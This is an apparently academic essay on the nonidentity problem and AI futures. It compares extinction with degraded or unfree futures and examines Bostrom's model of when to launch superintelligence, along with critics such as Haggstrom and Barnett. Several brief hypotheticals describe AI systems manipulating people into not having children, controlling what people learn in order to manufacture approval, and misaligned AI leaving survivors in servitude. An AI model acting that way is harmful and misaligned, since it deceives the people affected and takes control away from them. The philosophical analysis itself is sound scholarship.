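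The deaths don't explain why many people think extinction is far worse than a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. Parfit thought that the difference between killing 99 percent of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between killing 99 percent and killing no one. If only the deaths count, killing the last 1 percent is about one ninety-ninth as bad as killing the other 99 percent. Heyd (2009), in *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem*, accepts this kind of result and replies to Parfit that "there are no crimes against humanity; only crimes against humans." He thinks Parfit must be assuming that history has a purpose that extinction would frustrate.

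In our example, total welfare is 8,060 lower in violent extinction than after careful development. The difference between careful development and quiet extinction accounts for 7,980 of this, and the killing accounts for the other 80, or about 1 percent. Anyone who thinks violent extinction is a hundred times worse than the deaths it involves must believe that the missing people matter, or that something else of value has been lost.

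To separate the two parts of extinction completely, suppose that AI companions become so enjoyable that people gradually stop having children. No one is lonely or afraid, robots care for the old, and the last person dies peacefully in old age. People could complain if an AI system had manipulated them into losing interest in families, and a few who had wanted children but could not find partners might also have a complaint. But we can imagine that everyone chose freely and no one regretted it.

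A real decline would probably take several generations, and the last people born might have few friends their own age. If their lives were worth living, they could not object to earlier decisions without which they would never have existed. But by the dating rule, a girl who was already alive when the last couples decided against children could complain that those decisions left her lonelier. Under Scanlon's test, we would have to weigh her loneliness against the burden of having an unwanted child. That burden would probably outweigh her loneliness, although she might reasonably ask people to make other arrangements for her.

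Extinction might also wrong people who are already dead. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong those of our forebears who sacrificed their lives or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This objection at least suits a theory that requires victims, since these people did exist, but it seems too weak to explain why quiet extinction would be a disaster. A soldier who died in 1944 so that children could grow up free did not die in vain if several generations did. It is also hard to believe that what we owe him could oblige anyone to have a child.

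Without such a victim, the view implies that a voluntary and painless end to humanity would wrong no one. Heyd doubts that a voluntary collective suicide would be a crime, and says that if it were, it would be a lesser crime than murder. Parfit, by contrast, thought it deeply mistaken to see nothing bad in the end of the generation that chose to live for a thousand years. Roberts can explain why no person's loss counts against that outcome, but her explanation will not satisfy people who think it bad for some other reason.

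### Accepting the degraded future

The reasoning that permits quiet extinction also permits choosing the degraded future over careful development. In the original example, no one who lives in the degraded future could have fared better, and the hundred people who would have had 80 lose out only by never existing. Under the existence condition, the degraded future therefore can't be worse than careful development, and choosing it can't be wrong. Narrow views in general permit this choice.

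Roberts doesn't think that most real policies are like this. In *Why Wear Blinders?* (2019) she rejects Boonin's approach to many apparent nonidentity cases, because she thinks that the same people could have existed and been better off. In one of her examples, Warren has a dish in which a sperm and an egg are about to join. If he leaves it alone, Percy will be born healthy. Warren adds a chemical that causes Percy to be born impaired, but if he hadn't added it, he would have thrown the contents away. Boonin agrees that Warren acts wrongly, because his first decision was to tamper with the dish, and that decision left Percy worse off. Boonin and Roberts both condemn leaving people worse off than they could have been. They disagree about the many cases in which the same people would have been very unlikely to exist otherwise.

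Boonin and Heyd both accept that if no one could have been better off, the choice is not wrong on that account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this response "biting the bullet." Heyd accepts it because he finds the alternatives worse. An impersonal view implies that we have a duty to create happy people and that the world became better when human beings evolved, and he believes neither. He also objects that theories that consider identity in some cases and ignore it in others give no principled account of how the two parts fit together.

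Heyd's version is more extreme than Roberts's. He thinks someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing, not even zero, just as someone without a bank account has no balance. He infers that a child's own interests give us no reason to create a happy child or to avoid creating a suffering one. In the miserable future, the hundred people at −5 would then have no complaint about being created, though they could still complain about anything done to them after conception. Many people will count this heavily against Heyd's view, since the miserable future seemed the clearest case of wronging people who are not yet born.

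Heyd tries to soften this result by blaming the parents for their character rather than for what happens to the child. Suppose one couple can have only a seriously ill child, while another could have a healthy child by waiting a year but refuses to wait. The two ill children suffer equally, but we sympathise with the first couple and condemn the second. He concludes that we must be judging the parents. We could similarly call a government callous if it chose the degraded future for a small gain to its own citizens.

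Kershnar (2015), in a review of Boonin's book on the nonidentity problem, reports that Boonin sees nothing vicious in creating people with good lives when doing so harms no one. Kershnar disagrees. He imagines a God who creates a trillion people with lives barely worth living, when with slightly more effort he could have created a different trillion with wonderful lives. Kershnar thinks this God cares too little about happiness to be perfectly virtuous. That seems right, but it does not help Heyd. If being indifferent between 20 and 80 is a fault, the likely reason is that 80 is better, and Heyd denies that it can be better when no one gains.

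Boonin also argues directly for accepting the verdict, and Kershnar considers this his best argument. Wilma can conceive a blind child now, or take pills for two months and conceive a different, sighted child. It isn't wrong to have the blind child if the alternative is having no child, and it isn't wrong to have no child if the alternative is having a sighted child. Boonin argues that if we may choose the first option over the second, and the second over the third, we may choose the first over the third. So it isn't wrong for Wilma to have a blind child instead of a sighted one. By the same reasoning, if we may choose the degraded future over quiet extinction, and quiet extinction over careful development, we may choose the degraded future over careful development.

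The principle this argument relies on fails in other cases. For example, a passer-by could save one or both of two trapped children, but would lose both arms either way. She may save one instead of doing nothing, and she may do nothing instead of saving both, because the sacrifice is so great. But if her only options are saving one and saving both, it would be wrong to leave the second child behind. Boonin could reply that the second child exists and has a complaint, whereas Wilma's sighted child will never exist. This is a real difference, but if he relies on it, his argument assumes that a wrong needs a victim and gives no independent reason to believe it.

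Boonin could permit the degraded future and still condemn quiet extinction. In response to a case of Tim Mulgan's in which people could prevent human extinction, he says it is plausible that they would be wrong not to. He argues that the human species has great value, and that it is wrong to let something of great value be destroyed if we can prevent it with little sacrifice. He admits that this means giving up the claim that every wrong act wrongs someone. The argument does not condemn Wilma, because she destroys nothing of value by conceiving one child instead of another. But it does apply to quiet extinction in our example, since people could save the species by choosing the degraded future, and the present generation would lose nothing, having 12 each either way.

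If the survival of *Homo sapiens* is enough to preserve the value Boonin sees in the species, the miserable future preserves it just as well as careful development does. Finneron-Burns asks us to imagine a world in which every human life is wretched, and suspects that most people would not think humanity had survived there. She quotes Johann Frick's view that the value of humanity gives us a reason to ensure that it survives "in a flourishing state". If Boonin agreed, he could object to the miserable future too, but he would have to explain why it doesn't matter whether later people flourish at 20 or at 80.

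## The view that only people alive now count

The second response counts only what happens to people alive today. Roberts and Finneron-Burns also count what later people suffer, but not losses borne by people who never exist.

On this view, only the ten present people count in the five-outcome example. They get 12 each in the degraded future, the miserable future and quiet extinction, so those three outcomes tie for first place, even though the miserable future contains a hundred people whose lives are worse than nothing. Careful development, at 10 each, comes fourth. The present generation would even have reason to gamble on hasty development. If it gives each of them 12 when it goes well and 4 when it kills everyone, they do better on average than under careful development as long as the chance of violent extinction is below one in four.

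### Expected lifespan with and without superintelligence

The stakes for present people could be much larger than this if advanced AI lengthened their lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) is the most detailed study of that possibility. Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than any human, if all that matters is how long and how well they live. He compares launching it to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation faces a small daily risk of death that adds up, while a patient who accepts may die during surgery but could gain many healthy years. Going without superintelligence isn't safe for present people either, since about 170,000 of them die every day.

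His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises expected lifespan if the chance of failure, *x*, is below about 97 percent, the point at which (1 − *x*) × 1,400 = 40.

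Bostrom also gives a general condition:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

- *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately.
- *m*₀ is the yearly rate at which people die without superintelligence, here 1/40.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after a successful launch.

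Someone who faces a constant death rate *m* can expect to live another 1/*m* years. A person can therefore expect *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years without a launch and (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ with one. The condition is that the second figure exceeds the first.

Suppose superintelligence adds only 20 years, so people could expect 60 instead of 40. Then *m*₁ is 1/60, and if quality stays the same, the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. It rises to 67 percent if life after the launch is twice as good. Even a modest medical benefit would therefore justify a risk that most people would find appalling, if people should care only about their average lifespan and value a year in the distant future as much as next year.

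### How long to wait

Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, but some people die before the launch and miss its benefits. His formula implies that people should delay the launch until the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. This threshold doesn't depend on the initial risk.

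If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should wait until it reaches about 19 percent. That takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and eight months if it starts at 20 percent. The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths.

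Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. He applies a discount rate of 3 percent, so a year of life counts for less the further away it is. He also considers what happens if life is twice as good after the launch, and if extra years have diminishing returns, so that each is worth less to someone who already has many. The table gives the waiting times he finds best when the initial risk is 50 percent.

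| Yearly fall in risk | All years count equally | 3% discount rate | Discounting, and life twice as good | Discounting, better life and diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
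| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting greatly changes the original choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. At 3 percent, the 40 years that people can expect without superintelligence are worth about 18 years at full value, and the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33. The acceptable risk then falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to 72 percent. Further improvements in quality matter less and less, because once life after the launch is good enough, the choice depends on the chance of surviving to live it.

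Bostrom's allowance for diminishing returns is probably too small. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. The setting he takes from health economics implies that people would refuse this bet, but would accept it if heads gave them about 2.6 times their remaining life. Someone with 40 years left would then risk immediate death on a coin flip for a chance of 102 years, which few people seem likely to do.

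In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system and can study it directly. Bostrom concludes that developers should often move quickly until they have the system, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, the initial risk is 50 percent, and the best pause after the system arrives is 1.3 years. If developers could skip the five years of preparation, they should do so and still pause for only 1.3 years. We can calculate from his assumptions that this would raise the risk at launch from 20 percent to 26 percent. People alive today would accept those six extra percentage points of extinction risk to get the technology five years sooner.

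Medical advances that didn't depend on superintelligence would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could push the best launch date back considerably, and he models a sharp fall in death rates. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such advances are, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. He has replied that longevity medicine has made slow progress, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason for any pause to come late. The reply is sensible, but without an estimate we can't tell how much too short his waiting times are.

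### The old and the young

People alive today have different interests in the launch date. Suppose again that the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and that all years count equally. The threshold formula then implies that someone with ten years left should want to launch once the risk reaches 48 percent, which takes about four months. Someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years, until the risk reaches 13 percent.

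Bostrom accepts that there is a conflict here, and adds that giving priority to people who are worse off probably makes the best launch date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often can't wait. But his calculations average over everyone alive, while a theory based on complaints must account for what each person could object to. A healthy 20-year-old could object to an early launch that exposes her to a 48 percent chance of death, and her grandfather could object to a delay that he will probably not survive. Finding the date that gives the longest average life doesn't settle which of them has the stronger complaint.

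### What the calculation leaves out

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that only people alive now count, but that this stance may be one part of a more plausible view, so it is worth finding out what it implies. He leaves the impersonal perspective for later work, which he admits may never get done. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including aliens, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and digital minds with moral status. He concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions."

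In his model, a launch can go wrong only by killing everyone. Bostrom points out that misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. But survivors might live for centuries in servitude. If those lives were as bad as the hoped-for lives are good, each percentage point of risk of such servitude would count twice as heavily against launching as a percentage point of extinction risk, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

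Bostrom calls his stance person-affecting, but it is much narrower than most person-affecting views, which also count the people we do create. The difference matters even over short periods. If developers wait nine years, more than a billion children will be born before the launch, and a failed launch would kill them too. Their deaths count on most person-affecting views, but not if we consider only people who were alive when the wait began.

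People alive now also care about more than how long they live. Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's critics, objects that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom's answer to the first point is that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents, so these concerns might roughly cancel out. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom replies in *Full speed ahead!* that this covers only concern for people already alive. He also cares about future generations, and the calculation doesn't reflect that.

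*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, helps to explain why this omission matters. It argues that people who aren't purely selfish can partly protect themselves against their own mortality by having children, but can't protect themselves against extinction that way. A woman who hopes her family will continue loses much less by dying at 80 than by dying at 80 along with everyone else, but Bostrom's calculation counts the two losses as equal.

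Even a modest concern for later generations changes the result. Suppose that the initial risk of human extinction is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. If people count only their own years, and count them all equally, they should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent, and can expect to live another 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone who might come later, they could wait about 22 years, halving the risk to 16 percent, and still expect to live almost 700 more years.

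### Killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live longer

Bostrom says in a footnote that we can also read the probability of catastrophe as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One critic used this to replace a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with an equivalent deal, in which we kill 97 percent of people for certain and the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly better than 40, so the simple model favours this deal just as it favours the gamble, although almost everyone would find the deal monstrous.

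The critic adds that the gamble is worse than the deal if we care at all about what comes later, because survivors of the deal could have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave no one to do so. Anyone who rejects the deal should therefore reject the gamble too, unless they give no weight to future generations.

Bostrom has replied that the simple model is meant to show only that expected lifespan goes up, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what it omits. He also thinks there may be reasons to treat killing people chosen by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress. The deal would also leave some people with 1,400 years and others with nothing, which may trouble people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

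The first reply is fair, although under the later models, too, launching at high risk is sometimes the best choice. The second works better for a government that declines to stop AI development than for a company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone, because the company does more than allow the deaths. The point about equality rests on a real difference, since a failed launch treats everyone alike, but that is a poor defence of a gamble that could kill everyone.

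A better defence is that everyone could have the same reason to accept the gamble in advance, just as a patient may have good reason to accept surgery. This comparison makes consent important, and Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't mention it. Haggstrom concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answers a similar objection by saying that we can study what a choice would do for people without deciding who should make it. That is true, just as a doctor's estimate of the risks is useful whether or not the patient agrees to the operation. But such a study doesn't entitle anyone to impose the gamble on eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it.

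### Whether governments should reason this way

Another critic compares the stance to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing other people to avoid it. If earlier generations had reasoned like this, the critic says, they would have risked everything for a very slim chance of immortality, and there might be no one here now. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since the stance gives everyone alive the same weight and so isn't selfish. But the point about earlier generations is a good one, because each of them was once the generation alive now and would have had the same excuse for risking the existence of all later ones, including ours.

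Bostrom responds that governments already come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might live in the future. They spend much less on storing nuclear waste safely or preventing climate change than on what current voters want, and they leave large debts to their successors. The critic accepts this but denies that caring less about future people is the same as not minding if there are none. If we told politicians that everyone would become infertile but live happily until they died, nearly all of them would call it a catastrophe. This seems right, so governments' behavior supports giving the unborn less weight, but not ignoring them.

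Haggstrom worries less about what Bostrom believes than about how other people will use the paper. Bostrom writes that he adopts the stance only to study it. Haggstrom calls this "a kind of deniability clause" and fears that policymakers and AI executives will take the numbers literally. Bostrom grants that people may quote his conclusions without the qualifications, but he defends working out the implications of a position he doesn't fully hold, as philosophers routinely do. The paper would be easier to defend if it made only conditional claims. Its conclusion states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, but that depends on whether anyone besides the patients counts.

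Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, goes further than Bostrom in defending giving present lives heavy weight. He argues that if each potential future person has significant weight, and there could be more than 10²³ of them, the billions of people alive today hardly matter, a conclusion he finds ghastly. A pause in AI development could delay cures for diseases that are killing people now, including our own parents. He thinks a government that imposed a pause would harm them, much as someone would harm a patient by holding a gun to the surgeon's head to stop an operation.

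Barnett is right that a moral theory should not treat the interests of everyone alive as negligible. But this objection applies to counting every possible future person in full. We could still count the unborn by giving later generations limited weight, or by including only those who will actually exist. The surgeon comparison also leaves out the reason for a pause. If the operation had a substantial chance of killing everyone else in the hospital, we would not usually say that whoever stopped it had wronged the patient.

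Barnett says his case for faster development depends largely on the risk being low. He thinks delay would be rational for someone who puts the chance of extinction above about 50 percent, and that faster development looks better to someone who puts it below about 15 percent. He answers the objection that people want humanity to survive by saying that they spend most of their money on themselves and their children and save little for later generations. These habits are weak evidence of what people want, because no one expects their own savings to affect whether humanity survives. Someone who has never donated to asteroid research may still want their government to stop an asteroid and be willing to pay higher taxes for it.

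### If people alive now could live for millions of years

Caring only about people who already exist does not necessarily mean caring only about the near future. The philosopher Michael Plant argued that if only necessary people count, we should concentrate on short-run effects, because almost everyone in the far future will be a contingent person. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of technology, replies that some necessary people may still be alive then. If technology allowed them to live for millions of years, most of their lives would be in the far future. Even a 1 percent chance of living for a million years gives an average of 10,000 years, 250 times the 40 more years that people can expect now. People alive today might also come to think faster or be far happier than anyone is now.

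Shulman describes two other ways there could be a very large number of necessary people. First, there could be long-lived aliens in distant parts of the universe. Our actions cannot affect those regions until light from here has had time to arrive, so the aliens would exist whatever we do now, and our descendants might one day help or harm them. Second, people could copy their minds. If each copy counts as a continuation of the original person, the number of beings with a claim on us could grow without limit, although all would descend from people alive today. If copying instead ends the original person's life and creates new people, it makes little difference to the argument.

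The life-extension argument can reverse the ranking in the five-outcome example. Suppose the ten present people lived on into the later society and each gained as much welfare there as one of the later people has. Each would then have a welfare of 90 after careful development, 32 in the degraded future and 7 in the miserable one. Careful development would move from fourth place to first, even though the later people still counted for nothing.

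Longer lives, however, give present people little reason to wait for a safer launch, because someone who dies during the wait loses the extra years just as someone killed by a failed launch does. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, replacing 1,400 years of life with a billion slightly raises the risk at which people should launch, from 18.6 to 19.2 percent.

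## The view that people can be wronged by the decision that led to their birth

According to the third response, later people themselves have a complaint about the decision that led to their birth. Its defenders can accept that these people have lives worth living and would never have existed otherwise, but they think we can wrong people without leaving them worse off.

The slave-child case that Roberts used in her argument about chances is the closest model of an oppressive future whose inhabitants wouldn't exist without it. The case comes from Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals*. A couple agree to conceive a child and hand him over to a rich man as a slave. In the version in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), they want the man's $50,000 for a new yacht, and they know they can't back out once they sign the contract. The man turns out to be a fairly enlightened master, and the child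 grows up to have a life worth living, as he himself would insist. He doesn't wish he had never been born, though he would be much better off free.

Kavka calls what the couple did outrageous. But their son would almost certainly not have existed if they had turned down the money, and once they had signed, they could not both conceive him and keep him free.

Suppose a government lets a company deploy AI systems that end up controlling everyone's food, housing and work. People born two centuries later are effectively the company's property, and they exist only because of the deployment. Whoever rules them wrongs them directly, as the master wrongs the slave. It is harder to say whether the government wronged them too. In the five-outcome example, the present generation's gain of 2 each corresponds to the yacht.

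We can separate oppression from poverty by imagining two versions of the degraded future, each with a hundred later people with a welfare of 20. In the poorer version, they live freely under fair institutions but have far fewer resources than other people would have had after careful development. In the unfree version, they can't choose their work, move away or take part in government, but more comfort and better medicine exactly make up for this. On the comparative test, nobody can complain about either version, and total welfare is 2,120 in both. If the unfree people have something more to object to, comparing welfare can't show what it is.

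### Harm without a loss

Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, argues that an act harms people if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it. Her main example is a new radioactive waste policy that would be slightly more convenient for us than our present practices, but would later cause babies to be born deformed, children to be burned by acid rain, and adults to die young of cancer. None of these people would exist if we kept our present practices.

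Surgery seems to be a counterexample, because a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix cuts the patient open and causes her pain, yet we would normally say that he helps her. Harman thinks he does harm her, but that he may do so because she would otherwise suffer worse pain and soon die. This justification doesn't apply to the waste policy. Its victims get the benefits of being alive, but under our present practices other people would get similar benefits without the illnesses, so our convenience is the only thing left to weigh against the harm.

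In Seana Shiffrin's best-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gold bar falls from the sky as a gift and hits someone on the head. The gold more than makes up for the injury, but the injury is still a harm. Shiffrin's list of harms includes broken limbs, disabilities, pain and death. According to Harman, Shiffrin thinks that, roughly, all of these interfere with a person's ability to control her life through her will. Harman herself compares a person's condition with a healthy state of body and mind.

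Lukas Meyer is among the philosophers who define harm by a threshold. On this view, we harm people by bringing them into existence with a quality of life below some normal level, even if their lives are worth living. A government that ruins its farmland, knowing that people two centuries later will go hungry, harms those people even if careful farming would have led to different people being born. Meyer also says future people have claims against us, perhaps to enough of something or to an equal share. If we disregard a claim, we fail in a duty to the person who has it.

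Parfit doubted that harm could explain why such acts are wrong. Tammy, like Wilma in Boonin's argument, could avoid having a disabled child by waiting two months, but she conceives a deaf child now. Patty has a permanent condition, so any child of hers will be deaf. If deafness is a harm, as Harman assumes, both women cause the same harm, but Tammy seems to act worse. Harman answers that we always have to weigh a harm against the reasons for causing it. Tammy would only have to wait to avoid the harm, while Patty would have to give up conceiving a child at all. A government that chooses the degraded future over careful development is in Tammy's position, but it would be more like Patty if its only alternative were extinction.

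Suppose a hasty AI policy also led to two hundred later people instead of a hundred, and left fifty of them seriously ill. The good in the extra hundred lives could easily exceed the bad in the fifty illnesses. Harman would still think the policy wrong, because she holds that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them.

### Rights that are certain to be violated

Other philosophers appeal to rights. Magnusson (2018), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, discusses James Woodward's case of an airline that refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The airline saved Smith's life by turning him away, but it still violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination.

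The airline could have respected Smith's right by selling him the ticket, but the slave child's parents could not have respected their child's right, because the child would not have existed if they had refused the contract. Parfit therefore doubted that such parents violate a right at all. Woodward replies that creating someone whose rights you know will go unfulfilled is like making a promise you know you can't keep. Magnusson gives the example of a man who promises to help paint a friend's house, knowing that his heart condition rules out physical work. The man could have chosen not to make the promise, even though he can't help having the condition.

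David Archard, in *Wrongful Life*, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. I violate a child's right to something if I act so as to deny her the enjoyment of it.
2. I also violate that right if I knowingly and avoidably put her in a situation where she can't enjoy it.
3. If I bring a child into existence knowing that she won't be able to enjoy it, I knowingly put her in such a situation.
4. So I violate her right by bringing about her birth.

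A critic will question the third step, because we usually put people in a bad situation by moving them out of a better one, and the child had no earlier situation. The comparison with a promise helps here, because someone who makes a promise he cannot keep also creates the claim that he then fails to meet.

Earl (2011), in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, argues that we have no duties to future generations, because we can have obligations only to people who exist and future generations don't. Parfit's example of broken glass that wounds a child a century later makes this hard to accept, because the child surely has a complaint.

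That child would have existed anyway, so the case doesn't show that we can wrong contingent people. Magnusson proposes that contingent people have conditional rights. If we create them, they will have rights, and we will have wronged them if we create them where no one can fulfil those rights. Harman similarly recommends asking whom an act would harm if we did it, and whether those people would then have moral status, meaning that they would matter for their own sakes. People who decide against the act therefore don't need to identify someone to whom they owed that decision.

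### Giving due weight to whoever comes to exist

Rahul Kumar asks whether the people who made a decision took proper account of those it would affect. He uses Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, but applies it to types of person. As *Navigating Nonidentity* explains his view, we wrong a future person if we treat her according to a principle that could reasonably be rejected from the perspective of her type, described in general terms.

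Suppose an official approves a school without fire exits because adding them would take a few more months. She doesn't know who its pupils will be, and the delay would have changed who was born in the town. On Kumar's account, she has still wronged the pupils, whoever they turn out to be and even if there is never a fire, because anyone who was going to be a pupil there could have rejected a principle that let her trade their safety for a little time.

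Kumar's proposal resembles Wolf's, which also identifies later people by the positions they fill. But Wolf's later people object that they have 20 when the occupants of their positions could have had 80, while Kumar's object to the principle on which earlier people acted. It isn't obvious that the second objection belongs to them personally. Corey Katz describes the victim of a wrong as a "moral claimant" with a personal complaint against whoever committed it. If the official was merely thoughtless, perhaps a passer-by could object as well as a pupil could. Kumar can reply that the official was supposed to consider the pupils' safety, not the passer-by's.

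In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) draws on Kumar's work to ask when the wrong takes place. In his example, we could limit climate change for people who will live in two thousand years, but we spend the money on trivial benefits for ourselves. A generation living a century from now then solves the problem, so the distant people never suffer. Floris thinks we still wronged them, at the time we made our choice. He infers that they already had moral status then as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. We can respect a dead woman's wishes because they were hers, even though she no longer exists, and he thinks we can likewise respect the claims of people who don't exist yet.

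However, any particular future person is very unlikely to exist, even though there will probably be people of some description. Floris therefore needs Kumar's claim that it doesn't matter which people they are, and he adopts it when he discusses the nonidentity problem.

Floris doesn't think expected persons are our equals. He argues that being an expected person matters only because being an actual person does, and that something that gets its value from something else is worth less than its source. For example, the opportunity to educate poor communities is valuable only because educating them is, so educating them is worth more. It follows that present people come first when the interests are equally weighty. If we can either feed people who are hungry now or prevent equally serious suffering in the distant future, we should feed the hungry. But a distant person's vital interest can outweigh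 a present person's trivial one, so the later people's freedom could still outweigh our gain of 2 each.

The education example is weak support for ranking present people above future ones. An opportunity to get something is worth less than the thing itself, partly because you may never get it. That would be a reason to give less weight to people who may never exist, but not to people who almost certainly will.

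### The same welfare with and without freedom

These accounts give different verdicts on the two versions of the degraded future.

| What gives someone a complaint | Poorer but free, at 20 | Comfortable but unfree, at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Being worse off | No complaint | No complaint |
| Harman's bad states | Only if poverty makes people ill or shortens their lives | Only if captivity damages their health |
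| Loss of control over one's life, as in Shiffrin's account | No complaint if they still run their own lives | A complaint |
| Total welfare below a threshold | A complaint if the threshold is above 20 | A complaint if the threshold is above 20 |
| Too little of a particular good, such as freedom | No complaint if they have enough | A complaint |
| Violated rights | No complaint if their basic rights are secure | A complaint |
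| Lack of due weight, as in Kumar's account | Only if we may compare them with other people in the same position | A complaint |

A threshold separates the two versions only if it applies to particular goods. If it applies to total welfare, both groups are above it or both are below, because enough comfort can make up for any loss of freedom. Rights are better suited to separating the versions, since we don't usually think a slaveholder can respect a slave's right to freedom by providing better food.

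Harman would probably accept the poorer version if everyone in it was healthy. She discusses a policy of super-conservation, which would slightly slow the rise in our standard of living and make future people, who would be doing well anyway, vastly better off. Parfit thinks we clearly ought to make this kind of sacrifice, while Harman thinks it would be kind but not obligatory. She argues that poor children wouldn't have to give up an ice cream each to secure daily massages for fifty rich, happy adults. In our example, too, the people asked to make the sacrifice are the worst off, with 12 against the later people's 20.

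On Kumar's account, someone who will live after the transition to AI might reject a principle that let the present generation gain 2 by making people in that position 60 worse off. But this treats the people at 20 and the people who would have had 80 as the same people, and Wolf's proposal had the same problem. The unfree people can object, without relying on that comparison, that the present generation treated their freedom as something it could sell.

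### People who are glad to be alive

Parfit cites a letter to *The Times* from a man whose mother was fourteen when he was born. The man had a hard childhood but enjoyed his life, and he objected to a politician welcoming a fall in teenage pregnancies. Parfit suggests that even if the man's mother had violated his rights, he could waive them. Boonin compares such people to an unconscious patient. A surgeon may operate because the patient would agree if he could, or because he will agree when he wakes up.

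Magnusson replies that the patient already has an interest in staying alive when the surgeon operates, but before conception there is no one with an interest in being born. He also doubts that later approval can justify anything. If the patient wakes up and objects on religious grounds, the surgeon still did nothing wrong by operating on a reasonable assumption, so it's hard to see why the patient's thanks would have made the operation right. And if expecting later approval were enough, members of a cult would be justified in brainwashing an unconscious man as long as they were sure it would work. A government that used AI to control what people learn could produce approval in the same way.

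In an example of Harman's, a man survives a Nazi concentration camp, and what he learns there about life makes his own life better overall than it would otherwise have been. He values this so much that he doesn't wish the Nazis had left him alone. They still wronged him, and would have even if they had foreseen the benefit and acted for his sake.

This shows that someone can be glad of the results of an act and still have a complaint about it. But the prisoner would have existed if the Nazis had respected his rights, so it doesn't show that the slave child has a complaint. Magnusson uses another medical case to argue that the child does. If a surgeon must amputate your arm to save your life after a car crash, you have no complaint against him, unless he caused the crash so that he could operate. The slave child's parents likewise made sure that slavery was the best he could have. But here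 too, you would have been fine if the surgeon had not caused the crash, whereas the slave child would not have existed if his parents had turned down the offer.

The waiver objection also has a gap, because the slave child can be glad to be alive and still think that no one should sell a child. Harman notes that people can wish for something impossible, as a woman might wish that she had had the same child without being raped. Likewise, the slave child could wish that he had been born free. Although his parents could not have granted that wish, they could have refused to sell a child.

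### Where to draw the line

Boonin, among others, suspects that philosophers choose the threshold to get the verdicts they want. Harman makes a similar complaint about Woodward's list of rights. Woodward thinks that people have no right to keep an arm if a surgeon must remove it to save them, but do have a right not to be poisoned by nuclear waste, even if they could not have existed without the poisoning. Harman doesn't see why people would have the second right but not the first.

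Magnusson starts his answer with the rights that living children have, including rights to health care, food, shelter, and protection from neglect and abuse. If every child has these rights once born, we have a reason, independent of the nonidentity problem, not to create children whose rights no one can fulfil. He adds that it would be just as arbitrary to say that children are entitled only to lives worth living. That threshold seems natural only if we assume that wronging someone must leave them worse off.

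This reply supports having a threshold but doesn't show which one is right, and the choice matters a great deal in the unfree version. Bonnie Steinbock thinks children should have a reasonable promise of the things that make life good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. Comfortable slaves might have all of these. Archard's standard is that children should be able to enjoy a significant number of the rights in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. By that standard, the unfree people would probably have a complaint.

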